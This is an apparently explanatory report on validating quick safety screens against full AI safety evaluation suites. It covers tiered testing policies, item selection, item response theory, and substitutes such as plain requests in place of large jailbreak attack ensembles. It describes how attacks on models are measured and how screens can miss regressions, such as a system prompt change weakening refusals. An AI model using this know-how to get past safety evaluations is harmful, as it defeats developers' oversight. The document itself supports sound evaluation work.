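# Does a quick safety evaluation predict the full one? Validating a cheap screen against the complete test suite

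## What a quick screen leaves out, and three meanings of "predicts"

Safety evaluations test how an AI system behaves when a user asks for harmful help, tries to trick it past its rules, or gives it a task in which it could do damage. Developers run them before releasing a model. Some teams want results far more often, because a system's behaviour can change with ordinary engineering work, such as another round of training, a rewritten system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), a new tool or an updated content filter. In this report, a "change" is any proposed new version of the model, the prompt or the surrounding software. The natural time to test a change is just before the team merges it into the shared version.

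A thorough safety evaluation can take experts weeks, which is too long to wait before merging a one-line edit to a prompt. Teams therefore run a quick screen, which is small and cheap, on every change, and run the complete evaluation, or full suite, much less often. The screen is useful to the extent that the team can infer from its result what the full suite would have found.

In both tests, an item is one test prompt or scenario, and a judge is the model, program or person that labels a response safe or unsafe. Many items include an attack, which is a rewording, a disguise or a series of messages designed to get past the system's refusals. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. If attacks succeed on 20 of 400 requests, the rate is 5%. A safety regression is a change that makes the system's full-suite result worse by more than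 a margin the team fixes in advance. With a margin of one percentage point, a change that raises the rate from 5% to 5.3% counts as harmless, and one that raises it to 6.4% is a safety regression.

### Why developers test in tiers

Two large AI developers have published how they divide quick tests from thorough ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on AI capabilities that could lead to severe harm, describes two kinds. "Scalable evaluations" are automated tests that measure proxies for a dangerous capability, such as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score set beforehand that suggests the model may have the capability. "Deep dives" check those findings with further evidence, which can include attacks by human experts, consultations with specialists, and laboratory studies by outside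 parties. OpenAI says it divides the tests this way to keep pace with its releases, which come more often now that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less new training.

Every model the framework covers goes through the scalable evaluations before release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, then reviews the results and can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, that it has not, or that a deep dive is needed. If no score reached its indicative threshold, the group may recommend no further action. Testing can therefore stop after the scalable evaluations, and experts might never examine a dangerous model that scores low on these proxies. OpenAI partly addresses this by calling for periodic deep dives to validate the scalable evaluations.

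OpenAI was still applying this framework in September 2026, although it had announced a revision the month before. That announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the framework's highest threshold for cybersecurity. On September 1, after further evaluations, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model does meet it. It is encouraging that the early and later assessments agreed, but we can't tell from one correct flag how many dangerous models an early assessment would miss.

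Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave its cheap tier a different job. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a preliminary assessment asked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment. Either of two conditions met that standard:

- The model's gain on automated tests in risky domains matched what a fourfold increase in effective compute would bring. Effective compute is a measure that combines the amount of training computation with improvements in algorithms.
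- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other techniques for getting more out of the model had accumulated. Anthropic counted calendar time here because it had no metric for the effect of such techniques.

The official in charge of the policy could also choose to order a comprehensive assessment. Otherwise, "no further testing is necessary" for a model below the standard. For a model above the standard, staff had to map the likely threats, run tests strong enough to show that the model lacked the dangerous skills, try to elicit those skills from versions without safety training, and forecast how later improvements would change the results. Anthropic wanted to finish this work and make the resulting decision within about a month.

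Anthropic's preliminary assessment measured how much capability had increased since the last thorough test. It did not directly predict what the next thorough test would find. This approach is reasonable where danger grows with capability, but it would work poorly as a pre-merge check, because an edit to a system prompt can weaken refusals without changing capability.

Anthropic has since replaced the two-step assessment and now does its most thorough analysis largely on a regular schedule. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July 8, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. Releases between reports still come with a system card, a published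 account of a model's test results. Anthropic aims to make the Risk Reports more thorough than the system cards. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports evaluations run before release and refers readers to the August Risk Report for the reasoning behind a raised estimate of alignment risk.

Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months. The company found that this interval pushed teams to favor frequent tests over comprehensive ones and better methods, and in October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months. In the notes to that revision, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. These included best-of-N sampling, in which the model answers several times and the best answer counts, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before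 it answers. Anthropic judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low.

Both companies' policies deal mainly with dangerous capabilities in new models, whereas a pre-merge check deals with the behaviour of successive versions of one system. OpenAI's process covers incremental updates only when they bring unexpectedly significant gains in capability, so most small edits would never enter it. Although the policies are good evidence for why developers test in tiers, they only weakly support the claim that a quick tier would catch a bad prompt edit.

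### Six ways to make a test cheap

A team can turn a full suite into a quick screen by making some or all of these cuts:

- Fewer items. A screen might keep 100 harmful requests out of 4,000. The score becomes noisier, and whole topics can drop out.
- Fewer repeated samples. Language models usually answer with some randomness, so the same request can meet a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. If a request succeeds one time in ten, a single sample exposes it 10% of the time. Ten independent samples expose it 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).
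- Weaker or fewer attacks. Plain requests and a handful of well-known tricks cost little. An attack program that rewrites its prompt hundreds of times in response to the model's refusals costs a great deal.
- Shorter conversations. A test of single questions and answers omits failures that develop over forty messages, or over several hours of work by an AI agent.
- A cheaper judge. A keyword search or a small model can stand in for a large model or a human expert.
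- A cheaper way of running the model. The team can allow less time for reasoning, switch off tools, or test a compressed copy.

The cuts distort the result in different ways. Removing items at random doesn't change the expected score but makes the measured score noisier. Removing attacks or conversation turns tends to lower the measured attack success rate, because the system has fewer opportunities to fail. Removing samples also tends to lower it when an attack counts as successful if any one of several tries succeeds. A cheaper judge or a cheaper way of running the model can shift the measured rate up or down.

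A quick screen deliberately skips much of the work that goes into a thorough test, and even a thorough test is incomplete. OpenAI runs its capability evaluations at the highest-capability settings, on model variants that almost never refuse for safety reasons, with the best supporting software available. It still treats the result of any one-time evaluation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

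A steady shortfall does little damage in a pre-merge check. If the screen always finds half the failures that the full suite finds, both before and after a change, the team can halve the margin. The dangerous case is a change that affects only the part of the test the team cut. For example, an engineer might alter how an assistant summarises older messages in long conversations, and the new summaries might omit the safety instructions. A screen made of single questions would give the same result for both versions, and adding another thousand single questions would not help, because the fault appears only in long conversations.

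### Ranking, estimating and deciding

When someone reports that a quick screen "predicts" a full suite, the word can carry any of three claims.

The ranking claim is that the screen puts a group of models in the same order, from safest to least safe, as the full suite does. Researchers usually measure this agreement with a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1. A customer choosing between four suppliers' models might need only the ranking.

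The score claim is that the screen estimates the full suite's score. If the full suite would find an attack success rate of 12%, the screen's estimate should be near 12%, perhaps after a statistical adjustment. A developer needs this kind of prediction to publish a figure or track a trend.

The decision claim is that the screen and the full suite either both pass a change or both fail it. A pre-merge check needs this claim because it passes or fails a single change. A high rank correlation across other companies' models does not establish that the screen and the full suite will agree on that change.

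A screen that does well at one of these tasks may do poorly at another. Suppose a screen's estimates of the full-suite attack success rate are right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of two percentage points. It is tested on four models whose full-suite rates are 3%, 12%, 30% and 55%. The closest two are nine points apart, and the screen would order that pair correctly about 99.9% of the time. In a study of those four models, the rank correlation would be nearly perfect and the average error reasonably small.

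Now suppose the same screen is used to compare two changes to a single system with a rate of 5%, and the margin is one point. One change raises the rate to 5.3%, which is harmless, and the other raises it to 6.4%, which is a safety regression. With the same independent errors, the screen ranks the two changes correctly only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A real pre-merge check may do better, because testing successive versions on identical items cancels some of the error. The team has to measure how much better on its own changes, since the comparison between unrelated models didn't test this.

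A screen can also give the right decisions when its scores are badly wrong. The one that always finds half the failures can do this if the margin is halved too.

An evaluation can also inform a decision in only one direction. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, keeps the scheme of automated tests followed by further evidence, and adds that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold but can't establish that it has. Many pre-merge screens could work similarly. A flagged change goes to the full suite or a human reviewer, where a false alarm comes to light, but no one checks a change that passes until the next full run. It therefore matters most that the screen's passes are reliable.

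### The fourfold table

A team checks a decision claim by running both tests on the same changes and counting the four possible outcomes. An organisation that proposes forty changes every working day proposes about 10,000 a year. Suppose the full suite identifies 200 of these as safety regressions, and assume for now that its results are correct. The screen flags 160 of the 200 regressions and 490 of the 9,800 harmless changes.

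| | Safety regression | Harmless change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen flags | 160 | 490 | 650 |
| Screen passes | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The columns give the screen's rates for each kind of change. Sensitivity is the share of safety regressions that the screen flags (160 / 200, or 80%). The false-negative rate is one minus the sensitivity, or the share of regressions that the screen misses by passing them (40 / 200, or 20%). Specificity is the share of harmless changes that the screen passes (9,310 / 9,800, or 95%).

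An engineer who has a screen result can use the rows to see how likely it is to be correct. Of the 9,350 changes that the screen passes, 9,310 are harmless, which gives a negative predictive value of 99.6%. Of the 650 that it flags, 160 are safety regressions, so about 25% of flags are correct. This share is called precision, and sensitivity is also called recall. OpenAI wants its capability evaluations to have "high precision and high recall".

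The screen's negative predictive value is 99.6%, but 98% of the changes were harmless to begin with. Passing the screen lowers the chance that a change is a safety regression from 2% to about 0.4%. That is a nearly fivefold reduction, but a screen that achieves it can still miss one regression in five.

The row figures also depend on how common safety regressions are. Suppose a riskier project produces 1,000 regressions in 10,000 changes, and the screen keeps the same sensitivity and specificity. It now flags 800 regressions and 450 harmless changes, and it passes 200 regressions and 8,550 harmless changes. The share of correct flags rises to 64% and the negative predictive value falls to 97.7%, though the screen itself has not changed. A team that uses another project's negative predictive value is therefore also assuming that project's rate of regressions.

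Raw agreement, the share of changes on which the two tests reach the same verdict, can be a misleading summary of the table. In the original example, the screen and the full suite agree on 160 regressions and 9,310 harmless changes, or 94.7% of the total. A program that passed every change without running a single item would agree with the full suite on all 9,800 harmless changes, or 98% of the total. It would score higher than the screen on raw agreement even though it would catch no regressions and so have a sensitivity of zero.

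Compared with passing every change, the screen gains one agreement for each regression it flags and loses one for each harmless change it flags, so it agrees with the full suite more often only if more than half of its flags are correct. If it catches 160 regressions, it must raise fewer than 160 false alarms among 9,800 harmless changes, which requires a specificity above 98.4%. Raw agreement counts a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. In a safety check a miss is usually worse, because it puts a less safe system into use, while a false alarm takes an extra test run or an hour of someone's attention.

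It is fairer to compare the screen with other ways of using the same effort. If the team runs the full suite only on flagged changes, it does 650 full runs instead of 10,000 and finds 160 of the 200 regressions. If it picked 650 changes at random, it would expect to find 13. On these numbers the screen is well worth having, even with about three false alarms for every correct flag.

But the same routine leaves the bottom row of the table blank. A team that runs the full suite only on flagged changes will learn of the 160 and the 490, but not of the 40 regressions among the 9,350 changes that the screen passed. It can't calculate the false-negative rate until it also runs the full suite on some of those changes.

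## Choosing a small set of test items

If the full suite has 4,000 items and a team can run only a few hundred each time the system changes, it must decide which ones to include in the screen. It can draw them at random, take a set number from each category of harm, choose items that distinguished well between earlier models, or have a program select each item based on the system's answers so far. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 119 papers on shrinking benchmarks, which are published sets of test items with a scoring rule, and found no compression ratio that is safe for all benchmarks.

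### Random draws

Choosing items at random requires no data on earlier models, but the resulting score is noisy. If a system fails 5% of 4,000 items, its failure rate on a random 100 of them will typically differ from 5% by about 2.2 percentage points.

More elaborate methods often do no better than random selection. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, compared several of them on 70 benchmarks. On the 44 text benchmarks, with 10% of the items kept, random selection gave scores that differed from the full score by 3.2 points on average. The average difference was 3.3 points for tinyBenchmarks, which selects items with a statistical model of past results, and 6.8 points for Anchor Points, which groups items that past models answered alike and keeps one from each group.

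A few random draws give very inaccurate scores. AI models tend to pass and fail the same items, so an easy draw inflates every model's score, and testing more models doesn't average the error away. Ling and colleagues reduce this risk with BestRand. It runs a few inexpensive "probe" models on a pool of items, draws many random subsets from the pool, and keeps the subset on which the probes' average scores come closest to their averages on the whole pool. Compared with competing methods, it halved the risk of a large error and cut the average error by 16%.

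A shared error of this kind matters less in a pre-merge check. Suppose the old and new versions answer the same 100 items, and their results correlate at 0.9 across items. Leaving aside randomness in the answers, the error in the difference between their scores is √(2 × (1 − 0.9)), or about 0.45, times the error in either score, so the 2.2-point error in each score becomes an error of about 1 point in the difference. If each version answered its own random draw of 100 items, the error in the difference would be about 3 points. This is a strong reason to give both versions the same items, however the team chooses them.

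### Quotas for each category of harm

If 40 of the 4,000 items concern one category of harm, a random draw of 100 will contain none of them about 36% of the time. The team can prevent this with stratified sampling, which means dividing the suite into groups, or strata, and drawing some items from each.

The simplest rule is to sample the same percentage from every group. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, divides more than 200,000 English and Chinese prompts into 20 groups, sorting unsafe prompts by risk category and language and safe ones by language only. It then takes a random 1% of each group. This keeps the mix of the original collections, but small groups contribute few items. A fixed quota per group gives them more weight. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse, takes ten prompts from each of 14 hazard categories. It adds 60 harmful prompts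 from real conversations, with a cap on each category because three topics dominate what users send.

Choosing the same number of items from each category distorts the raw average, so the team has to reweight the results. Suppose a system fails 2% of the 3,600 items in one category and 20% of the 400 in another. Its full-suite failure rate is 3.8%, but a screen with equal numbers from both would average 11%. Multiplying each category's rate by its share of the full suite and adding the results brings the estimate back to 3.8%.

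Neyman allocation is a rule for getting the most precise average from a fixed number of items. As *TS-Neyman* (2026) defines it, the rule samples each stratum, or group of items, in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of the results within it. For pass-or-fail items with failure rate p, that standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Suppose a suite has 900 items with a 1% failure rate and 100 items with a 30% rate. Size times standard deviation is about 90 for the large group and 46 for the small one, so a screen of 100 items should take 66 from the large group and 34 from the small one. Sampling in proportion to size alone would take 90 and 10.

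Neyman allocation has a serious drawback for a safety check. If the system never fails in a category, its results there have no spread, so the rule gives that category no items, even though a bad change to the system could cause failures there.

Stratifying also adds little precision. In the experiments in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), equal and proportional allocation both had about 91% of the squared error of a simple random draw, and an approximation to Neyman's rule had 84%. The better reason to use quotas is coverage, because a system can be much weaker in one category than in another. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that three models, after a standard form of safety training, answered harmfully on 8% of prompts about physical harm and 33% of those about economic harm. In categories that each made up less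 than 5% of the training data, the combined rate was 30%, against 17% in the rest. A new round of training could easily weaken a system in one neglected category while barely changing its overall average.

### Learning from past models' answers

A team that has full-suite results for many models can arrange them in a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. Two nearly identical columns suggest that one of the items is redundant. An item that every model passes doesn't help tell the models apart.

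Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, treat choosing test items as a standard statistical problem. They start with the item whose results are most informative about the models' overall scores. They then repeatedly add the item whose relevance is highest relative to its overlap with the items already chosen, and fit a regression that predicts the full score from the selected items. With 30 past models and 5% of the items, this method predicted scores and rankings better than older methods did, but it performed poorly with very few past models.

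*Learning More from Less* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation by giving each method only ten past models. With 50 items, random selection ranked new models better than Anchor Points on all three benchmarks in the main comparison, and better than tinyBenchmarks on two. On the third, random selection and tinyBenchmarks were nearly tied, with rank correlations of 0.861 and 0.863. However, tinyBenchmarks estimated the scores themselves more accurately. The paper's own method ranked models better than all three, but it needs access to the models' internal activations.

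A hundred earlier versions of a team's own system would fill the table with nearly identical rows. If they all refuse the same requests, the team learns little more about the items from a hundred versions than from one.

### Item response theory

Much of the work on selecting safety items uses item response theory, which psychometricians developed for human exams. It estimates how hard each question is and how well the question separates strong candidates from weak ones, whereas a plain percentage treats all questions equally. These estimates make it possible to compare the scores of people who took different versions of an exam.

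In the two-parameter version, the probability that a system answers an item safely is:

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- θ (theta) is the system's safety ability. A higher value means safer answers across the test. The scale usually puts the average model near 0, with a standard deviation of about 1.
- b is the item's difficulty. A system whose θ equals b has a 50% chance of answering safely.
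- a is the item's discrimination, or how steeply the chance of a safe answer rises as θ passes b. With a large a, systems just above b nearly always pass and systems just below it nearly always fail.

A program estimates all these numbers together by searching for the values that best fit the table of past results. To place a new system, it keeps each item's a and b fixed and looks for the θ that best fits the system's answers.

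The formula also shows how much each item helps to estimate θ. This quantity, called Fisher information, equals a²P(1 − P) here. It is largest when P is 0.5, because the answer is then hardest to predict. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) notes that the maximum is a²/4.

Suppose a system has θ = 1 and we can test it with two items, both with a = 2. One is a disguised request with b = 1. Since θ − b is zero, P is 0.5 and the information is 2² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. The other is a blunt request that nearly every model refuses, with b = −2. For this item, a(θ − b) is 6, P is 0.9975, and the information is 4 × 0.9975 × 0.0025, or about 0.01. It would take about a hundred blunt requests to provide as much information about this system's θ as the single disguised one. If the disguised request had a lower discrimination, a = 1, its information would fall from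 1 to 0.25.

Information adds up across items, and the standard error of θ is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. Four items with an information of 1 each give a standard error of 0.5. Adding information this way is valid only if, once θ is known, the answer to one item doesn't help predict the answer to another. Ten rewordings of the same request violate that condition, so together they provide much less information than ten separate items.

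### Adaptive tests and fixed sets

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied these formulas to safety benchmarks in two ways. One is an adaptive test, which takes over Hofmann and colleagues' procedure for testing capabilities:

1. Start with θ = 0, the average.
2. Among the unused items, find the one with the most information at the current estimate of θ.
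3. Give it to the system and record whether the answer is safe.
4. Re-estimate θ from all the answers so far.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out.

Suppose the first item has a = 2 and b = 0, and the system answers safely. The best estimate of θ rises from 0 to about 0.52. The rise is limited because the calculation also accounts for most models lying near the average. The program next picks an item with a = 2 and b = 0.5, and the system answers unsafely. The estimate drops to about 0.16, and the program searches for an informative item near that level.

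The other approach is to give every system the same fixed set of items. Spagliardi and colleagues tried several ways to choose that set. The simplest is to add up each item's information across the past models and keep the items with the highest totals. A greedy alternative adds one item at a time, each time choosing the item that most reduces the sum of the past models' standard errors.

The two can disagree even in a tiny example. Imagine one weak and one strong past model, and three items with the following information:

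| Item | Weak model | Strong model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Ranking by totals selects A and B, which both measure the weak model. The greedy method also picks A first, because A gives the lowest sum of the two standard errors (4.16, compared with 4.22 for B and 4.45 for C). Adding B would then reduce the sum to 2.96, but adding C reduces it to 2.15, so the greedy method picks C and its set measures both models.

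For a pre-merge check, a fixed set has large practical advantages. An adaptive test may give the old and new versions different items, which loses much of the benefit of comparing them on identical ones. It takes longer, because the program must wait for each answer before choosing the next item. It also needs a bank of items with known parameters, which, as *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes, may not exist for a new benchmark. Spagliardi and colleagues themselves recommend fixed sets when comparability and simplicity matter most.

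Some evidence favours adaptive testing on successive versions of one model. Hofmann and colleagues tested six language models at 61 to 94 points each during their initial training. They measured how much the score varied from one point to the next, relative to the overall gain. With 100 items, this figure was 30.5 for tinyBenchmarks and 6.1 for the adaptive test. But a model starts initial training with almost no ability and ends it fairly capable, so this result may not apply when the only change is one sentence added to a system's prompt.

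### Results on six safety benchmarks

Spagliardi and colleagues' study is one of the most direct tests of item selection for safety. It covers six benchmarks:

- AIR-Bench 2024 has adversarial prompts in 314 narrow risk categories.
- Anthropic Red Team consists of attacks written by people.
- HarmBench contains direct harmful requests.
- SafetyBench asks multiple-choice questions about safety.
- SimpleSafetyTests is a set of 100 prompts in five areas of harm.
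- The biology part of WMDP asks multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon, and a correct answer counts as unsafe.

The researchers took results for four of the benchmarks from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. They ran SafetyBench and WMDP themselves on 29 models, which took a day and cost about $100.

For each benchmark, they set aside ten models at random, used the rest to estimate the item parameters and build the fixed sets, and then tested the ten. They repeated this with 70 to 100 random splits and averaged the results. They measured success by the rank correlation between the ten models' order on the selected items and on the full benchmark.

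The table gives the number of items at which the adaptive test first reached a correlation of 0.90, and the last three columns compare the methods at that number. The adaptive test never reached 0.90 on SafetyBench, so for that benchmark those columns show the results at 3,000 items, where the researchers stopped.

| Benchmark | Models | Full size | Items for 0.90 | Adaptive | Greedy fixed set | Random |
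|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The exact count of six items on AIR-Bench is somewhat uncertain, because in the abstract listed by the ICML conference, Spagliardi and colleagues put the maximum saving on that benchmark at 99.7%, which would leave about 17 items. Random selection caught up with the adaptive test soon after 38 items, probably because AIR-Bench has few highly discriminating items and the adaptive test quickly uses them up. On Anthropic Red Team, the adaptive test stayed ahead up to about 260 items, a quarter of the benchmark.

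Random selection did slightly better on HarmBench and much better on SafetyBench, where it reached a correlation of 0.90 with about 556 items. The adaptive test did better on SafetyBench only with very small sets. At 19 items, its correlation was about 0.71, against 0.46 for random selection. The researchers expected clever selection to help most where items differ widely in discrimination. This helps explain the AIR-Bench result, but SimpleSafetyTests also benefited, even though its items are the most uniform of the six benchmarks. A team can't be sure in advance which method will work better on its own suite, so it makes sense to try both.

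*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger study of eight benchmarks and up to 192 models. About ten adaptive items were enough for rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 on three of the benchmarks, including HarmBench, and they estimated the full scores with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. With 50 items, random selection estimated the full score at least as well as adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks. Many teams can run more than 50 items per change, so random selection is a serious alternative for them.

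The same researchers found that estimates of discrimination can be unreliable. They split the models into two halves, fitted each half separately, and took the 25 most discriminating HarmBench items according to one half. In the other half, those items kept only 38% of their apparent discrimination, or 76% when the researchers used statistical priors that limit extreme estimates. Without such priors, a team would partly be selecting items that looked good by luck.

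### From ranking models to catching regressions

A screen can reach a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full suite and still misorder many models with adjacent ranks. With ten models, it could swap first and second place, third and fourth, and so on down the list, and the correlation would still be 0.94. The two versions in a pre-merge check are usually closer in score than any of those adjacent models, so a high rank correlation doesn't show that the screen can order them correctly.

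The random splits also make the test easier than real use would be. The models set aside come from the same period as those used to choose the items, and some may be close relatives of them, so the splits can't show whether the items will work for later, stronger models. The scoring is also coarse. On the four benchmarks with graded judgments, Spagliardi and colleagues counted an answer as safe only if it received the top grade, so a slightly improper answer scores the same as detailed instructions for a crime. They tested only single responses, not long conversations or the work of AI agents.

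For a safety check, the most important limitation of these methods is that they leave out most risk categories. Six AIR-Bench items can cover at most six of its 314 categories, assuming each item belongs to one. They can still rank models well because a model that is safe in one category is usually safe in others. But a change to a single system can make it less safe in some categories and not others. For example, after an engineer adds a medical reference tool, a system might start telling users which doses are lethal while still refusing as many requests about weapons and fraud as before. If medical items never separated past models well, the screen probably contains none.

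Items that every past model passed can't affect the order of those models, so dropping them is sensible for ranking. When Spagliardi and colleagues built their fixed sets, they discarded items whose results had a variance of 0.01 or less. With at most 82 models, a single differing result gives a variance of at least 0.012, so this rule removes only the items on which all the models had the same result. Adaptive tests also avoid such items, and *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) presents this down-weighting of "saturated" items as a natural benefit of the approach.

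Under item response theory, however, a change that makes a system less safe in general lowers its θ, and scores on the informative items fall before scores on the easy ones do. In the earlier example, a drop in θ from 1 to 0 would cut the chance of a safe answer to the disguised request from 50% to 12%, but the chance for the blunt request would only fall from 99.8% to 98%. This is a good argument for including informative items, but it depends on safety being a single quantity that rises or falls as a whole.

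Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested that assumption and rejected it. One common ability explained only 47% of the variation in the models' results across the eight benchmarks. Three abilities explained 77%: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and handling of harm that depends on context. Strictness was nearly unrelated to truthfulness. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. The researchers are confident that there are at least two separate abilities and less sure of the third.

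They also found 41 pairs of models that a 40-item ability test couldn't tell apart on any benchmark. More than half of these pairs were snapshots or size variants from the same company, the closest thing in the study to successive versions of one system. Yet the two models in a pair gave different results on a median of 1,052 of the roughly 5,000 items. Some of that difference is noise, since on one benchmark a model's answers typically differed from its earlier ones on 25% of items. Even so, an unchanged ability score does not guarantee unchanged behaviour, so a team should keep the result for every item and look at which ones changed.

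### A hybrid screen

A team can address these weaknesses by building its screen from three parts. Suppose the full suite has 4,000 items in 14 categories of harm, and the budget allows 300 items for each change.

**Informative items (75).** The team uses the greedy method on past models' results to pick 25 items for each of three abilities. Fixed tests of this size built by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated all three abilities with less error than random sets did, although the difference for contextual harm was tiny (0.065 against 0.067). This part should be the first to show a general loss of safety.

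**A fixed quota for each category (140).** The team draws ten items at random from each category and keeps those that every past model passed, because they can reveal when a change makes the model less safe. If the current version has a 99.5% chance of handling each of 40 such items safely, and failures are independent, it will fail three or more in only about one run in a thousand, so three failures after a change would be a strong warning.

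**A rotating random part (85).** The team shuffles the remaining 3,785 items and runs 85 each working day, so every item is used within 45 working days. A fresh random draw each day would leave more than a third of the items unused over the same period. The rotating part may reveal problems that the fixed items miss, and it makes it harder for engineers to tune the system to a known list, even by accident.

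The old version has to answer each day's new items too. Otherwise, a day with harder items would look like a safety regression. If all of a day's changes start from the same version, running the old version takes little extra compute, because the team can run it once in the morning and compare every change with it.

The team should score the three parts separately rather than merge them into one average, because the informative items over-represent borderline requests and the quotas over-represent small categories. They should compare each part with the old version's results on the same items and flag the change if any part gets worse by more than its own limit. Using three limits causes more false alarms. If each part wrongly flags 2% of harmless changes and the errors are independent, the whole screen will wrongly flag almost 6%.

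The split of 75, 140 and 85 is only a starting point, because the studies of item selection compared methods across different models, not across changes to one system. A team with full results for only ten or so models should probably drop the informative part and give those places to the other two parts. Once a team has run the full suite on enough changes to find some real regressions, it can check which part of the screen would have caught each one and adjust the split.

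## Replacing an expensive test with a cheaper kind of test

Selecting items makes a full suite shorter, but each remaining item takes as much time and compute as before. If each harmful request requires a half-hour attack on the model, even a 300-item screen takes days. A team can save much more by measuring something that takes less compute and inferring the full suite's result from it. The substitute might be a plain request with no attack, a reading of the model's internal activations, or a set of scores on other benchmarks. A team can also keep the test as it is and run the model with less compute.

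A substitute test predicts the original test's results only while the relationship between the two in past models continues to hold, and it may not hold after the next change to a model. A random sample of the original test's items doesn't depend on this relationship.

### Plain requests in place of attacks

*Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) compares several quick tests with a large automated attack. The attack combined six methods that together tried 727 inputs for each harmful request, and it counted as successful if any input obtained a harmful answer. The researchers ran it on 33 open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, using 300 harmful requests, for a total of more than seven million attempts.

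The ensemble took an average of 1,731 seconds per request on one high-end graphics processor, so testing a single model on all 300 requests would take about six days. Sending the same requests with no attack would take about five minutes.

Across six families of models, ranking the models by the success rate of plain requests gave almost the same order as the ensemble, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. Kendall's correlation was 0.83, so, ignoring ties, the two tests put about 11 of every 12 pairs of models in the same order. Beyer and colleagues also tried two other substitutes, which had lower Spearman correlations. One begins the model's answer for it with a few words of agreement (0.79). The other alters the numbers that represent the input inside the model, which requires access to its weights (0.90).

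This supports using plain requests to rank models, but not to estimate their scores. Plain requests usually succeeded less than 5% of the time, except on models that the ensemble could break almost every time. A straight line fitted the relationship poorly, so a team couldn't get the ensemble's success rate by multiplying its plain-request rate by a constant. The other two substitutes gave better linear fits and might suit a team that needs to estimate the ensemble's rate.

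Plain requests ranked models best only when the researchers used about 50 or more of them. Suppose plain requests succeed 1% of the time on one model and 3% of the time on another. With 25 requests, both models will score zero about 36% of the time, so the test can't rank them. With 300 requests, this almost never happens. Safer models need more requests for the same reason. If the two rates were 0.1% and 0.3%, both models would still score zero about 37% of the time with 250 requests. The figure of 50 comes from small models that are now old, so a team with a well-defended system should expect to need many more.

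One of the experiments resembles a pre-merge check. Beyer and colleagues trained a single model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, for between 1 and 300 steps with a safety method called circuit breaking, and tested the resulting versions. All three substitutes broadly followed the ensemble's success rate, and plain requests ranked the versions most accurately. This is encouraging, but every version came from one procedure meant to make the model more robust, and the versions probably differed much more than a model does before and after a typical edit.

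A screen made up of plain requests also can't test whether a system recognises disguised ones. If an engineer simplifies the part of the system that does this, the system may refuse plain requests exactly as before, and the change would pass the screen.

### Reading activations without generating text

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. If they revealed how safe the model is, a team could skip the work of generating answers and judging them. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *N-GLARE*, proposed a method that works as follows:

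1. Give the model stored conversations of four kinds: ordinary ones, attacks, the same attacks with the model's replies replaced by a fixed refusal, and conversations that repeat a harmful request openly.
2. Just before each reply, record the activations and average them within the lower, middle and upper layers. Each conversation then becomes a path through a space with many dimensions.
3. Find the region that the ordinary conversations occupy. At each step of every path, measure the angle between the path's direction and the direction that leads straight out of this region.
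4. Compare the angles from two kinds of conversation, stage by stage, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measure is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate.

The final score is the average of two ratios. The first divides the separation between attacks and ordinary conversations by the separation between open harmful requests and ordinary conversations. It is high when a disguised request changes the model's activations about as much as an open one does. The second divides the lowest separation between attacks and refusals during the conversation by the highest. It falls if that separation drops sharply partway through, which Lin and colleagues interpret as the attack wearing down the model's tendency to refuse.

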